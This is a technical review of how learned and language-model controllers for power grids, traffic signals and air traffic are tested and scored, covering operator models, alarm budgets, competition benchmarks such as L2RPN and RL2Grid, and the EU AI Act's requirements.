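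*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated chemical plant. One group of participants had a suggestion box that named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and another had only the written procedures. A comparison like this can reveal automation bias only if some of the suggestions are wrong. But if too many are wrong, participants become more suspicious than they would be at work, where bad advice might come once a month.

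*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that many studies recruit lay people or paid online workers, who may make little effort and do not represent the experts who would use the system.

*Alarm overload* occurs when alarms arrive faster than people can handle them. If ten arrive each minute and an operator can handle six, 40 are waiting after ten minutes. An operator who takes them in order will reach the next alarm to arrive almost seven minutes after it sounds. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the operators had only five minutes to decide.

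In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether sorting alarms by importance helps operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in four groups with different kinds of support. One group saw every alarm, and another had the less critical ones filtered out. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with filtering made significantly fewer errors in this scenario (p = 0.034), but its error rate was no different in two scenarios without a flood.

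The queue example would predict this pattern, but the evidence is moderate. Amazu and colleagues' table for these two groups contains 31 comparisons, of which seven fell below p = 0.05, while chance alone would probably produce one or two.

In the *out-of-the-loop problem*, people who mostly watch automation lose track of what it is doing, and when it fails they have to work out the state of the system before they can act. An earlier analysis of many studies concluded that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, considered the evidence for this weak in complex work. They tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and found no trade-off. Critics dispute their methods, so a tester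 should measure the effect for the controller in question instead of assuming it.

Researchers need several kinds of evidence to recognise when an operator is out of the loop. A presentation published by SINTEF (2018), a Norwegian research institute, describes a nuclear experiment in which automation took the plant from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when the automation failed. The researchers narrowed down a list of possible out-of-the-loop events using task performance, video, simulator logs, interviews, and buttons for marking whether an operator was in the loop.

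The display may also affect how operators perform. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed nuclear crews on making the automation's activity directly visible. A test should give operators the screens they would use at work, because a bare research display may confuse them more than the real one would.

### The attention budget

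The 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition represented the operator with a single number, the *attention budget*. Marot and colleagues designed it so that controllers would call for help when they most needed it. Sending an alarm costs 1. The budget regains 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3, and a controller with less than 1 left cannot send an alarm. With five-minute steps, the budget $\alpha_t$ changes as follows:

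$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the controller sends an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One used alarm takes 16 hours to recover. If a controller with a full budget sends alarms at 14:00, 14:15 and 14:30, it cannot send another until about 06:00 the next morning, so it cannot warn the operator of a blackout that evening.

An alarm is useful if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes is best. With less than 10 minutes, an operator would have no time to study the problem. An alarm more than an hour ahead would not be specific enough. The controller also has to identify which of three areas the trouble will start in.

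A week without a blackout earns the full 100 points for alarms. A blackout without a useful warning costs 200 points. If there was a useful warning $m$ minutes ahead, the formula printed in the paper gives

$$100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the area was right and 0.67 if it was wrong. But the scores that Marot and colleagues publish for individual failures do not fit this formula. They fit a squared penalty:

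$$100\left(1 - \left(\frac{35 - m}{25}\right)^2\right) F$$

The table compares the two, taking $F$ as two thirds.

| Warning before failure | Published score | Squared penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 56 | 56 | 40 |
| 40 minutes | 64 | 64 | 53.3 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 20 minutes | 42.7 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 | 13.3 |

Even if the controllers named the right area, the linear formula would give 60 for a warning at 45 minutes and 80 for one at 40, still lower than the competition's scores. The competition therefore penalised badly timed alarms less than its description suggests. Anyone who reimplements the test from the printed formula will get lower scores.

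The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%. Averaging the alarm scores equally over the 24 test weeks does not reproduce the leaderboard under either formula, so the organisers may have weighted the weeks unequally.

### What the 2021 controllers did

The two best controllers, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. SupremaciaChina gave a useful warning in 4 of its 8 failures, and xd_silly in 5 of its 8.

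These shares depend heavily on where the warning window ends. In six of the seven failures without a useful warning, the controller sent an alarm exactly ten minutes before the blackout. The published window includes that moment, but those alarms were scored as too late. If they had counted, xd_silly would have warned of all 8 failures and SupremaciaChina of 7. Most of these blackouts came soon after the opponent disconnected an important line, which left little time for a warning.

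The remaining miss was a budgeting mistake. SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout in January and did not have enough budget left for another. Its budget was below 1 for 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for xd_silly. Xd_silly searched up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve the overload. SupremaciaChina mainly followed rules based on current overloads and disconnected lines.

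Neither was good at naming the area. If the squared formula is correct, only one of the nine useful warnings named the right area, while random guessing would have been right about three times.

The score also doesn't show how often the controllers sent unnecessary alarms, because it doesn't penalise them in a week without a blackout. Xd_silly sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 over its roughly 132 simulated days. That is 17 for each failure with a useful warning. SupremaciaChina sent about 26. Some of these alarms may have come at moments of real danger that the controller then survived, but the operator would have had to investigate them all.

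Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios that neither of their two controllers completed. One controller did nothing and the other searched for remedies. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave a useful warning in 14 scenarios for the passive controller and 10 for the other. Adding a check on what would happen if another line failed raised these numbers to 21 and 13. A passive controller's failures are easier to predict because it takes no action that could prevent them. A high share of useful warnings can therefore mean that the controller fails in obvious ways.

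### What the budget leaves out

The simulated operator never acts, so after an alarm the simulation continues towards the same blackout and only the score changes. The results show whether a controller can predict its own failures, but not whether anyone could have prevented them.

The modelled operator also never makes mistakes or gets tired. An alarm uses the same amount of the attention budget on a quiet afternoon as it does late in a night shift during a storm. Marot and colleagues describe trust as rising after relevant warnings and falling after irrelevant ones, but their budget recovers at the same rate after both. They set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes and note that later competitions may adjust it.

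A tester could add some of this without much work. After each alarm, the simulator would draw a response time and a probability that the operator chooses a good action, make both worse if there have been many recent alarms, and apply the action to the grid. Finding realistic numbers for the response times and probabilities would be difficult.

### Error probabilities from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have estimated such numbers for decades through *human reliability analysis*. In SPAR-H, a widely used method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, an analyst starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by factors for the conditions the operator faces. The basic probability of an error in diagnosing a problem is 1 in 100. High stress doubles it, and so does a moderately complex problem. Barely adequate time, about two thirds of what the task normally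 needs, multiplies it by 10.

Suppose an operator normally needs 30 minutes to study an overload. With a 35-minute warning, high stress and a moderately complex problem, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is $0.01 \times 2 \times 2$, or 4%. With a 20-minute warning, the factors multiply to 40. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the probability below 1:

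$$\frac{0.01 \times 40}{0.01 \times (40 - 1) + 1} = 0.29$$

So losing 15 minutes raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 4% to 29%.

An analyst could apply this to xd_silly's eight failures. xd_silly gave no useful warning in three of them, 20 minutes' warning in one, and 35 to 45 minutes' in four. If a correct diagnosis always saved the grid, the expected number of blackouts would fall from 8 to about 3.4. But four of the five warnings apparently named the wrong area, and SPAR-H has a factor of 50 for misleading displays. Applying it to those four raises the expected number to about 6. The method makes these assumptions explicit, but the analyst must still judge whether naming the wrong area counts as misleading, and here that judgement affects the result more than the length of the warning does.

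Amazu and colleagues similarly criticise these methods for needing several steps of expert assessment and not producing objective data about a particular situation. The methods are also usually applied before or after an event, so they cannot track an operator during it.

Analysts validate human error probabilities by counting errors in simulators. The US nuclear regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit two collections of this simulator data while updating a newer method for digital control rooms. South Korea's HuREX records licensed operators in full-scope simulators, and the laboratory's own SHEEP complements it with simplified experiments. The laboratory examined how self-checking, peer checking and automation affect reliability. All this evidence concerns nuclear plants, where procedures cover much of the work. Grid operators rely more on experience and improvised studies,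 so a tester should use the nuclear factors to compare designs and be wary of the absolute probabilities.

### Simulated operators

A *cognitive model* simulates the steps between an alarm and an operator's action: noticing the alarm, recalling similar situations, predicting what an action would do, and carrying it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) cites such a model of grid operators by Greitzer and others, in which the operator matches cues from the grid to experience and mentally simulates an action to anticipate its effect.

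Such a model can represent alarm overload directly, because each step takes time. If reading an alarm takes ten seconds and trying a remedy in the study tool takes four minutes, the simulator can calculate which alarms the operator will reach before the deadline for deciding. It can also show when a controller's alarm interrupts the operator partway through trying a remedy for an earlier problem.

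Estimating response times and error rates requires data from people, and fatigue is hard to measure. *Perceived stress, coping strategies, HRV-based stress index, and attentional performance* (Šimůnková, Kozáková and Hon, 2026) examined stress and attention in 30 road-tunnel operators over a 12-hour day shift. However, a score on an attention test does not directly give the probability of missing an alarm. To validate a cognitive model, a tester should fit it to data from some operators and check whether it predicts the response times and mistakes of others. A model that only reproduces the data used to build it may fail when the screen layout changes.

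A tester can also have a *language model play the operator*, giving it what is on the screen, the procedures and a description of the shift. Unlike a fixed set of probabilities, the model can respond to a vaguely worded alarm, telephone a simulated colleague or question a recommendation. It is cheap enough to use in thousands of episodes and may reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to program.

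A language model is a poor imitation of a human operator in other ways. It can read 40 alarms at once and doesn't get tired, so the simulation won't reproduce alarm overload unless it limits what the model sees and how fast it may respond. Telling the model to act exhausted only produces its guess at how an exhausted person would behave. If the controller under test is built on the same language model, the simulated operator may make the same mistakes as the controller and approve bad recommendations that a person might have caught.

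To validate a language model as a simulated operator, testers would give it and real operators the same situations, including some with wrong advice, and compare how often and how quickly each accepts that advice. Matching real operators only on correct answers would be weak evidence, because the simulated operator must also make realistic mistakes. Without this comparison, testers can use simulated conversations to find problems but should not calculate failure rates from them.

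### Experiments with real operators

Experiments with operators avoid these modelling problems, but they are slow and hard to compare. There is still no standard way to evaluate the assistance systems that grid dispatchers use, according to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*.

AI4REALNET, an EU research project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027, is trying to build a common set-up. Its InteractiveAI platform came out of an earlier project at the French research institute IRT SystemX. The platform shows operators a live view of the network, a timeline of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions from the AI that they can adopt (Bessa 2026, in *AINETUS*). As of February 2026, the project planned to connect the components on a machine at RTE in April.

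Publications on InteractiveAI cover plans for tests more than results. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out plans for two validation campaigns. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's summary of the project's work up to September 2025, describes protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience on the platform, and a longer list of performance measures. It doesn't give the number of participants or any findings from them. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists one publication that evaluates a tool with grid operators, but that evaluation used different software.

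*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses in its control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to prevent overloads, with evidence for and against each. Offering a choice is meant to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. Operators make every decision and carry it out themselves.

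All eight senior operators who used the tool took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours and opening the drawing of a substation. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Three operators then used the tool freely on broader tasks and rated it.

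| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that operators can use the tool, but weak evidence about safety. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the AI never gave a poor suggestion, so the study could not measure whether operators would notice one. The workload scores also show little stress, but only three operators gave them, and two of those had done especially well on the first tasks. The sample is small even for judging whether operators can use the tool. None of the eight operators failed, but the failure rate among similar future users could still be up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

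Air traffic control offers more demanding models for such tests. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), expert instructors assess AI controllers on the regulator-certified simulator curriculum that Britain uses for human trainees. This holds the AI to a standard that people already have to meet, although it tests the AI's skill more than its cooperation with an operator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified controllers can also question the AI, intervene and replay the run.

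The simulator can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, but only when no person is taking part. At that speed, 10,000 one-hour scenarios take 200 hours of computing. With a person in each, they would take 10,000 working hours, or about six years for one controller. Experiments with operators can therefore rarely estimate the probability of a rare failure.

Simulations with human operators can measure how well people and software share ordinary work. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* reports simulations in which human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. A safety test would also have to make the digital controller fail suddenly at that traffic level, because the person would then be responsible for more aircraft than anyone is now allowed to handle alone.

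Most decisions in a control room also involve several people. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) includes a simulation, with several human roles, of trains that drive themselves while a driver stays in the cab. Its wider assessment covers drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers. Testing one operator at a time would miss a failure in which each person assumes another has answered the alarm.

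Expert participants are scarce, so researchers often start with novices. In a series of nuclear studies for the NRC, the research team developed the tasks in three large experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. Grid researchers could start with engineering students, provided they repeat the important comparisons with working operators.

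### Which method for which question

| Question | Method | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the controller tell when it needs help? | Attention budget | Compare its costs and warning window with how operators handle real alarms |
| How much does a shorter warning or a worse display matter? | Human reliability analysis | Compare its probabilities with errors that trained crews make in simulators |
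| When will alarms and tasks pile up? | Cognitive model | Predict the delays and mistakes of operators whose data did not shape it |
| What misunderstandings could arise? | Language model as operator | Compare its decisions with operators' decisions in the same situations, including bad advice |
| Will operators catch this controller's mistakes? | Experiment with real operators | Repeat it with other crews and at other times of the shift |

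A large test can combine these methods. Testers can run a simple operator model in every episode and list the cases in which the outcome depends on the operator's decision. Real operators then work through a few dozen of these cases without knowing which recommendations are wrong. The testers use the operators' response times and mistakes to replace the assumed values in the simple model, then run all the episodes again. The sessions with real operators should include long uneventful stretches, because operators who expect a crisis every half hour will watch the controller more closely than they would on an ordinary night.

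## Scoring learned controllers

A one-week simulation records every flow, voltage, switching action and outage. To judge a controller, testers have to condense thousands of these records into a few metrics, and their choice of metrics can reverse the ranking of two controllers.

### Five measures of safety

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Steps until the episode ends | How many customers lost power |
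| Limit violations | Steps with a line or voltage outside its limits | Whether any harm followed |
| Energy not supplied | The power customers went without, multiplied by the time | Near misses |
| Expected loss | The average loss, with each scenario weighted by its probability | Whether the loss comes in many small events or a few huge ones |
| Worst-case loss | The largest loss in any run, or the average of the worst 1% | How likely the loss is |

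Suppose testers run two controllers through the same 1,000 weeks, drawn at their real-world frequencies. Controller A cuts off no customers in 998 weeks and blacks out the whole grid in the other two. Controller B cuts off a few customers in each of 100 weeks to protect the rest.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with any loss | 2 | 100 |
| Energy not supplied in each of those weeks | 20,000 MWh | 500 MWh |
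| Average per week | 40 MWh | 50 MWh |
| Average of the worst 1% of weeks | 4,000 MWh | 500 MWh |
| Largest loss | 20,000 MWh | 500 MWh |

Controller A scores better than B on average but has a worse worst case. A's lead is even larger when the score is survival time. Under rules like Grid2Op's defaults, where the loss of any customer ends the episode, A completes 99.8% of the weeks and B only 90%. Many grid operators would probably still choose B, because restarting a whole grid is much harder than reconnecting a few districts.

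A's lower average is also uncertain because it depends on two events. Its 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 144 MWh a week, compared with about 41 to 61 for B. The test therefore doesn't show which controller has the lower expected loss.

A controller's worst observed loss can only grow as testers add runs, so comparing two controllers on this measure requires the same number of runs for each. Testers can use failures found by a search program to estimate the worst case, but including them in the average without weights would distort it.

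### What a single score can hide

The 2020 power network competition ranked controllers by their average score over 24 weeks. According to Marot and colleagues, a controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that does nothing, 80 for completing a week, and up to 20 extra points for reducing operating costs.

Suppose one controller completes 18 of 24 weeks and, in the other six, lasts only as long as doing nothing would. It scores 60. A second controller completes 21 weeks but has an immediate blackout in each of the other three, so it scores 57.5. The second controller ranks lower even though it has half as many blackouts.

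The average also didn't show what time of year controllers failed. In the part of the competition with an opponent, every controller failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was higher. Marot and colleagues note another flaw, which is that a controller could lose up to 20 points by failing only a few steps earlier than one that did nothing.

The 2026 competition combined an operation score and a low-carbon score, each between −100 and 100:

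$$\text{score} = 0.8\,C_{\text{operation}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{low-carbon}}$$

A gain of 100 points for renewable energy use can therefore hide a loss of 25 points for operation. The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 weeks in the validation phase and scored 72.93. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 but scored only 64.39. They have not found the cause of the lower score. The two phases used different scenarios, so the lower score does not show that the controller got worse. But someone who saw only the scores would assume that it had failed more often.

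The alternative is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm and compare costs only among controllers that meet all of them. For a grid, testers could limit the share of weeks with a blackout, the energy not supplied in the worst 1% of weeks, and the hours that lines spend overloaded. A controller could not then make up for blackouts by operating cheaply. The British airspace simulator in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* also uses separate measures: losses of separation for safety, fuel use for efficiency, and compliance with agreed handover conditions for procedure. By contrast, the primary measure in the 2026 railway competition is a single normalised total of rewards, according to Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*.

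Testers should compare each limit with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate instead of the measured rate. Otherwise a short test is easier to pass than a long one, since a poor controller can easily get through ten weeks without a blackout.

### RL2Grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany on *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that standardised the tests so that researchers could compare learning methods directly. It has 39 tasks on seven Grid2Op networks with 14, 36 or 118 substations, and some networks include maintenance, an opponent or batteries. In 32 tasks the controller changes the topology, choosing from a list of 50 to more than 73,000 actions, depending on the task. In the other seven it adjusts the output of power stations. An episode lasts a month, compared with a week in most of the competitions.

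Marchesini and colleagues tested three common learning methods, DQN, PPO and SAC, on the topology tasks. They ran each method alone and with two simple rules based on what operators do. The idle rule takes no action while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule returns the grid to its original layout during these periods, one substation at a time. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived when controllers had the shortest list of actions to choose from.

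| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule | Best result of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On the larger grids, even the best controllers kept the power on for only eight or nine days on average. Adding a rule that any operator could write down helped more than changing the learning method. When the controllers could only adjust production, none kept the power on for more than a quarter of the month on any of the four grids. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and took these figures from the end of it, so longer training might have raised them.

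RL2Grid also offers 64 versions of the topology tasks with separate safety limits. Half of them forbid any shortage of power and any isolated part of the grid. The other half limit overloads. At each step $t$, the overload cost is

$$C(t) = \sum_{\ell} \left(O_{\ell,t} + D_{\ell,t}\right)$$

where $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is over its limit and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected it because of an overload. The total over the episode has to stay below a fixed threshold.

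This cost treats a line at 101% of its limit the same as one at 150%. It also stops growing when the episode ends, so a controller that blacks out the grid in the first hour could stay within the overload limit. Testers therefore need to apply the blackout limit and the overload limit together. Even then, the blackout limit counts a shortage of 1 MW and the collapse of the whole grid as one violation each, because RL2Grid does not measure the energy not supplied.

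Training with these limits did not produce safer controllers. Marchesini and colleagues tried a version of PPO that adds a growing penalty whenever the controller breaks a limit. Even on the 14-substation grid, it failed to learn effective control, often broke the limits, and caused worse overloads than the versions trained without limits. They suspect that the penalties made the task harder to learn. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, extends the tests to several controllers that share one grid.

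### Checking each action before it happens

Another approach is to check a learned policy's actions while it runs, without changing the policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a program that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would push a power line past a set limit, the program blocks it and the controller does nothing instead. Malik combined this check with a *hierarchical* controller, in which a learned policy chooses a general action and a lower layer decides whether to carry it out.

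Malik trained the controllers on a 14-substation grid. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours. In the stress test, a line failed and the controller had to keep the grid running. These are averages over 20 episodes:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
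| Hierarchical policy with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check more than tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy. But it did not keep the lines within their limits, although Malik describes it as a hard guarantee. After a line fails, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, and a check that can only replace a bad action with no action will not relieve them.

The third row is weaker evidence about the check, which blocked only one action per four episodes. Most of the improvement must have come from the hierarchical policy or its restricted choice of actions. The stress test did not include that policy without the check, so its results cannot separate the policy's effect from the check's. A controller that survives all 20 episodes could still fail in up to 14% of such episodes, at 95% confidence.

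Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. All four variants, including the ordinary policy without a check, survived all 200 steps. The ordinary policy's highest line load averaged 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. The test was evidently too easy to show whether the check helps on a larger grid. The grid's size is also unclear. Malik describes it as having 118 points, but its 59 lines and 37 loads match RL2Grid's 36-substation grid.

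### The best grid results of late 2026

Controllers that plan ahead now keep the 14-substation grid running for almost all of a four-week scenario (8,064 steps). *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method known for playing chess and Go. Before acting, the controller explores a tree of possible action sequences in the simulator.

| Controller | Average survival | Standard deviation |
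|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% | not given |
| Best version of PPO | 91.80% | 1,372 steps |
| AlphaZero, original reward | 92.83% | 1,323 steps |
| AlphaZero, simple survival reward | 98.43% | 515 steps |

The reward that depends only on whether the grid survives worked better than rewards that combined several goals. The search also performed well without a learned policy or a learned estimate of the outcome to guide it.

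An average survival of 98.43% could be mistaken for a blackout in 1.57% of months, but the true share is higher because most failures come partway through. If the average shortfall from a full month is $m$ steps and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share of months that end early is at least

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For the best AlphaZero version, $m$ is 127 and $\sigma$ is 515, so at least about 6% of the months ended in a blackout. For the best PPO version, at least about 19% did. Both percentages are approximate because Zetto and colleagues averaged the figures over four training runs. They also took each run's result from its best point in training, which tends to overstate a controller's performance.

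The 118-substation grid of the 2026 competition is much harder. The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, one of the top five entries, had a blackout in 19 of the 208 final weeks, or about 9%. The 95% range for its failure rate is roughly 6% to 14%.

This controller has no learned decision rule. It uses optimisation and approximate power-flow calculations to propose actions, simulates their effects ten minutes ahead, and takes the best. A conventional optimisation program for production and batteries contributed most. In the team's own tests, the controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks, but only 631 without this program. It was fast enough, taking less than 0.77 seconds for 99% of decisions and 10.2 seconds for the slowest.

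Krame Kadurha and colleagues also added learned parts. A model that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, and the best model for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Models trained to predict which actions would survive later faults ranked them only slightly better than chance. They caution that these results apply only to the models they tried. Still, a high score in a competition for learned controllers is not necessarily evidence that learning helped.

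### Traffic signal benchmarks mostly score delay

The best-known benchmark for learned traffic signal controllers is RESCO, which Ault and Sharon published in 2021. It runs in SUMO, on road networks modelled on the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. LibSignal, a library that Mei and colleagues released in 2022, lets researchers run the same controller in both SUMO and CityFlow. The standard scores in RESCO and LibSignal measure traffic flow, such as travel time, delay and queue length, and don't include crashes or conflicts between vehicles.

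This leaves out a trade-off between delay and safety. Suppose a learned controller reduces the average delay from 30 to 27 seconds by changing the lights 120 times an hour instead of 60. Each change forces some approaching drivers to choose between braking hard and crossing late, so roughly twice as many drivers face that choice. The benchmark would record only the three seconds saved. SUMO can already log conflicts and emergency braking, so researchers could add a safety score without building a new simulator.

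Ault and Sharon found that earlier learned controllers performed poorly with realistic junction layouts and different sensors. A fairly simple method, in which each junction learns separately, beat more elaborate ones in many cases. The conventional controllers in these benchmarks are mainly fixed timings and simple rules such as *max pressure*, which gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. Beating these controllers is weak evidence that a learned controller would beat a system like SCOOT that engineers have tuned for a particular city. For a fair comparison, the conventional system would need the same detectors and as much tuning as the learned one.

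### AI4REALNET's protocol

AI4REALNET, the EU project described earlier, has the most extensive published plan for scoring controllers. According to CORDIS, the plan includes 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across power grids, railways and air traffic. The measures cover reliability, efficiency and how well a controller adapts. Perturbation agents imitate failures and cyberattacks, and the project scores the recovery with measures like those of Tjhay and colleagues.

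By May 2026, the project had published results for individual controllers and tools, but CORDIS listed no report from either of the two planned validation campaigns. The last software release is planned for March 2027.

A controller scored on 62 measures will look good on some by luck, so testers should decide before the campaign which few measures determine whether it passes.

### What score is good enough?

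The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic or the supply of electricity. Safety components include any component whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's preamble describes them more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A program that relieves overloaded power lines could fit both descriptions, but one that sets ordinary green-light times is harder to classify because traffic signals cannot work without some timing program.

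The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Most relevant here, the supplier must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, though the Act does not say what those thresholds should be. For these two kinds of infrastructure, suppliers generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

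The original 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their original 2025 deadline for the supporting technical standards. Developers can find the date that now applies in the current consolidated text. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers how a company manages quality and does not address how often a controller may black out a grid.

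Human performance can also set the standard. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) requires an AI agent for air traffic control to meet key performance measures that human controllers must also meet. Grid operators could similarly test experienced staff and the AI on identical scenarios. This would show whether the AI handles ordinary disturbances as well as staff do now, but not how often either would cause a rare blackout.

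Regulators could base the permitted failure rate on existing reliability targets. North American planners often aim to limit generation shortages to one day in ten years. If a regulator allowed a controller to cause one blackout in ten years, or 520 weeks, the controller would need to complete about 1,560 simulated weeks without a failure, by the rule of three. The 208 weeks of the 2026 final would be too few even if a controller completed them all.

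A pass mark also has to specify the scenarios. In the 2026 competition, the opponent in each of three regions was scheduled to attack about every 32 hours, far more often than important lines fail on most real grids. A controller that failed in 9% of those weeks would therefore not necessarily fail in 9% of real weeks. A usable standard would fix the failure rate, the mix of scenarios, the simulator, the largest acceptable loss and the confidence level.

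## Testing language-model agents as operators

A learned policy receives numbers and returns an action. A language-model agent also reads its instructions, the operator's request, manuals and the output of its tools, and any of this text can change what it does. For example, an agent might relieve an overload when an operator asks it to "fix line 12" but only describe the problem when asked to "look at line 12", even though the grid is in the same state. Most models also generate text partly at random, so identical inputs can lead to different actions.

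A scenario for a language-model agent has to specify the model's version and instructions, the wording of each request, the documents the agent can read, the tools it can call and what those tools return when they fail, as well as the starting state, demand, weather and faults. Testers have to restart the count of runs if the supplier updates the model or an engineer rewrites the instructions, as they do after retraining. They also have to repeat each scenario, because a single success may have been luck.

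The simulated clock has to keep running while the agent works. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the operators had five minutes to decide. An agent that spends four of them calling study tools leaves a person one minute to read its advice. A simulator that pauses until the agent answers would hide this delay.

### Two government testbeds

The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, has developed two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The older one, Mjölnir, tests AI models that support grid operations and planning. Users upload a model, and the testbed attacks it to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal confidential data, and how well it performs during failures. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (April 2026) says that users can compare models on equal terms and see which is most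 robust.

Stormbreaker, released in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model, but the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), lists five other things that affect the outcome of a test: the model's system instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment.

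One of Stormbreaker's two methods, *configuration transfer*, changes one or more of these components and measures the effect. With three versions of each component, there are 729 combinations, but only 13 differ from a chosen starting configuration in at most one component. At 20 runs each, testing only those 13 takes 260 runs instead of 14,580. Changing one component at a time can miss failures that need two changes. For example, if both the instructions and a tool give the line limits, removing either source may do no harm, but an agent with neither has to guess the limits.

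The other method, *limit discovery*, makes a scenario harder until the model fails. On a grid, a tester could raise demand, remove more lines or allow less time. Testers need to measure a success rate at each level, because a single run per level would be misleading. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at every level has only a 35% chance of passing ten levels in a row, and its first failure would look like a limit even though the added difficulty didn't cause it. Neither of the department's announcements gives results for any model.

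### The search for dangerous double outages

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on *PowerAgentBench-SS*, a benchmark for steady-state grid studies. The models had to find the pairs of line outages that would do the most damage, a common engineering task, with too few calculations to check every pair.

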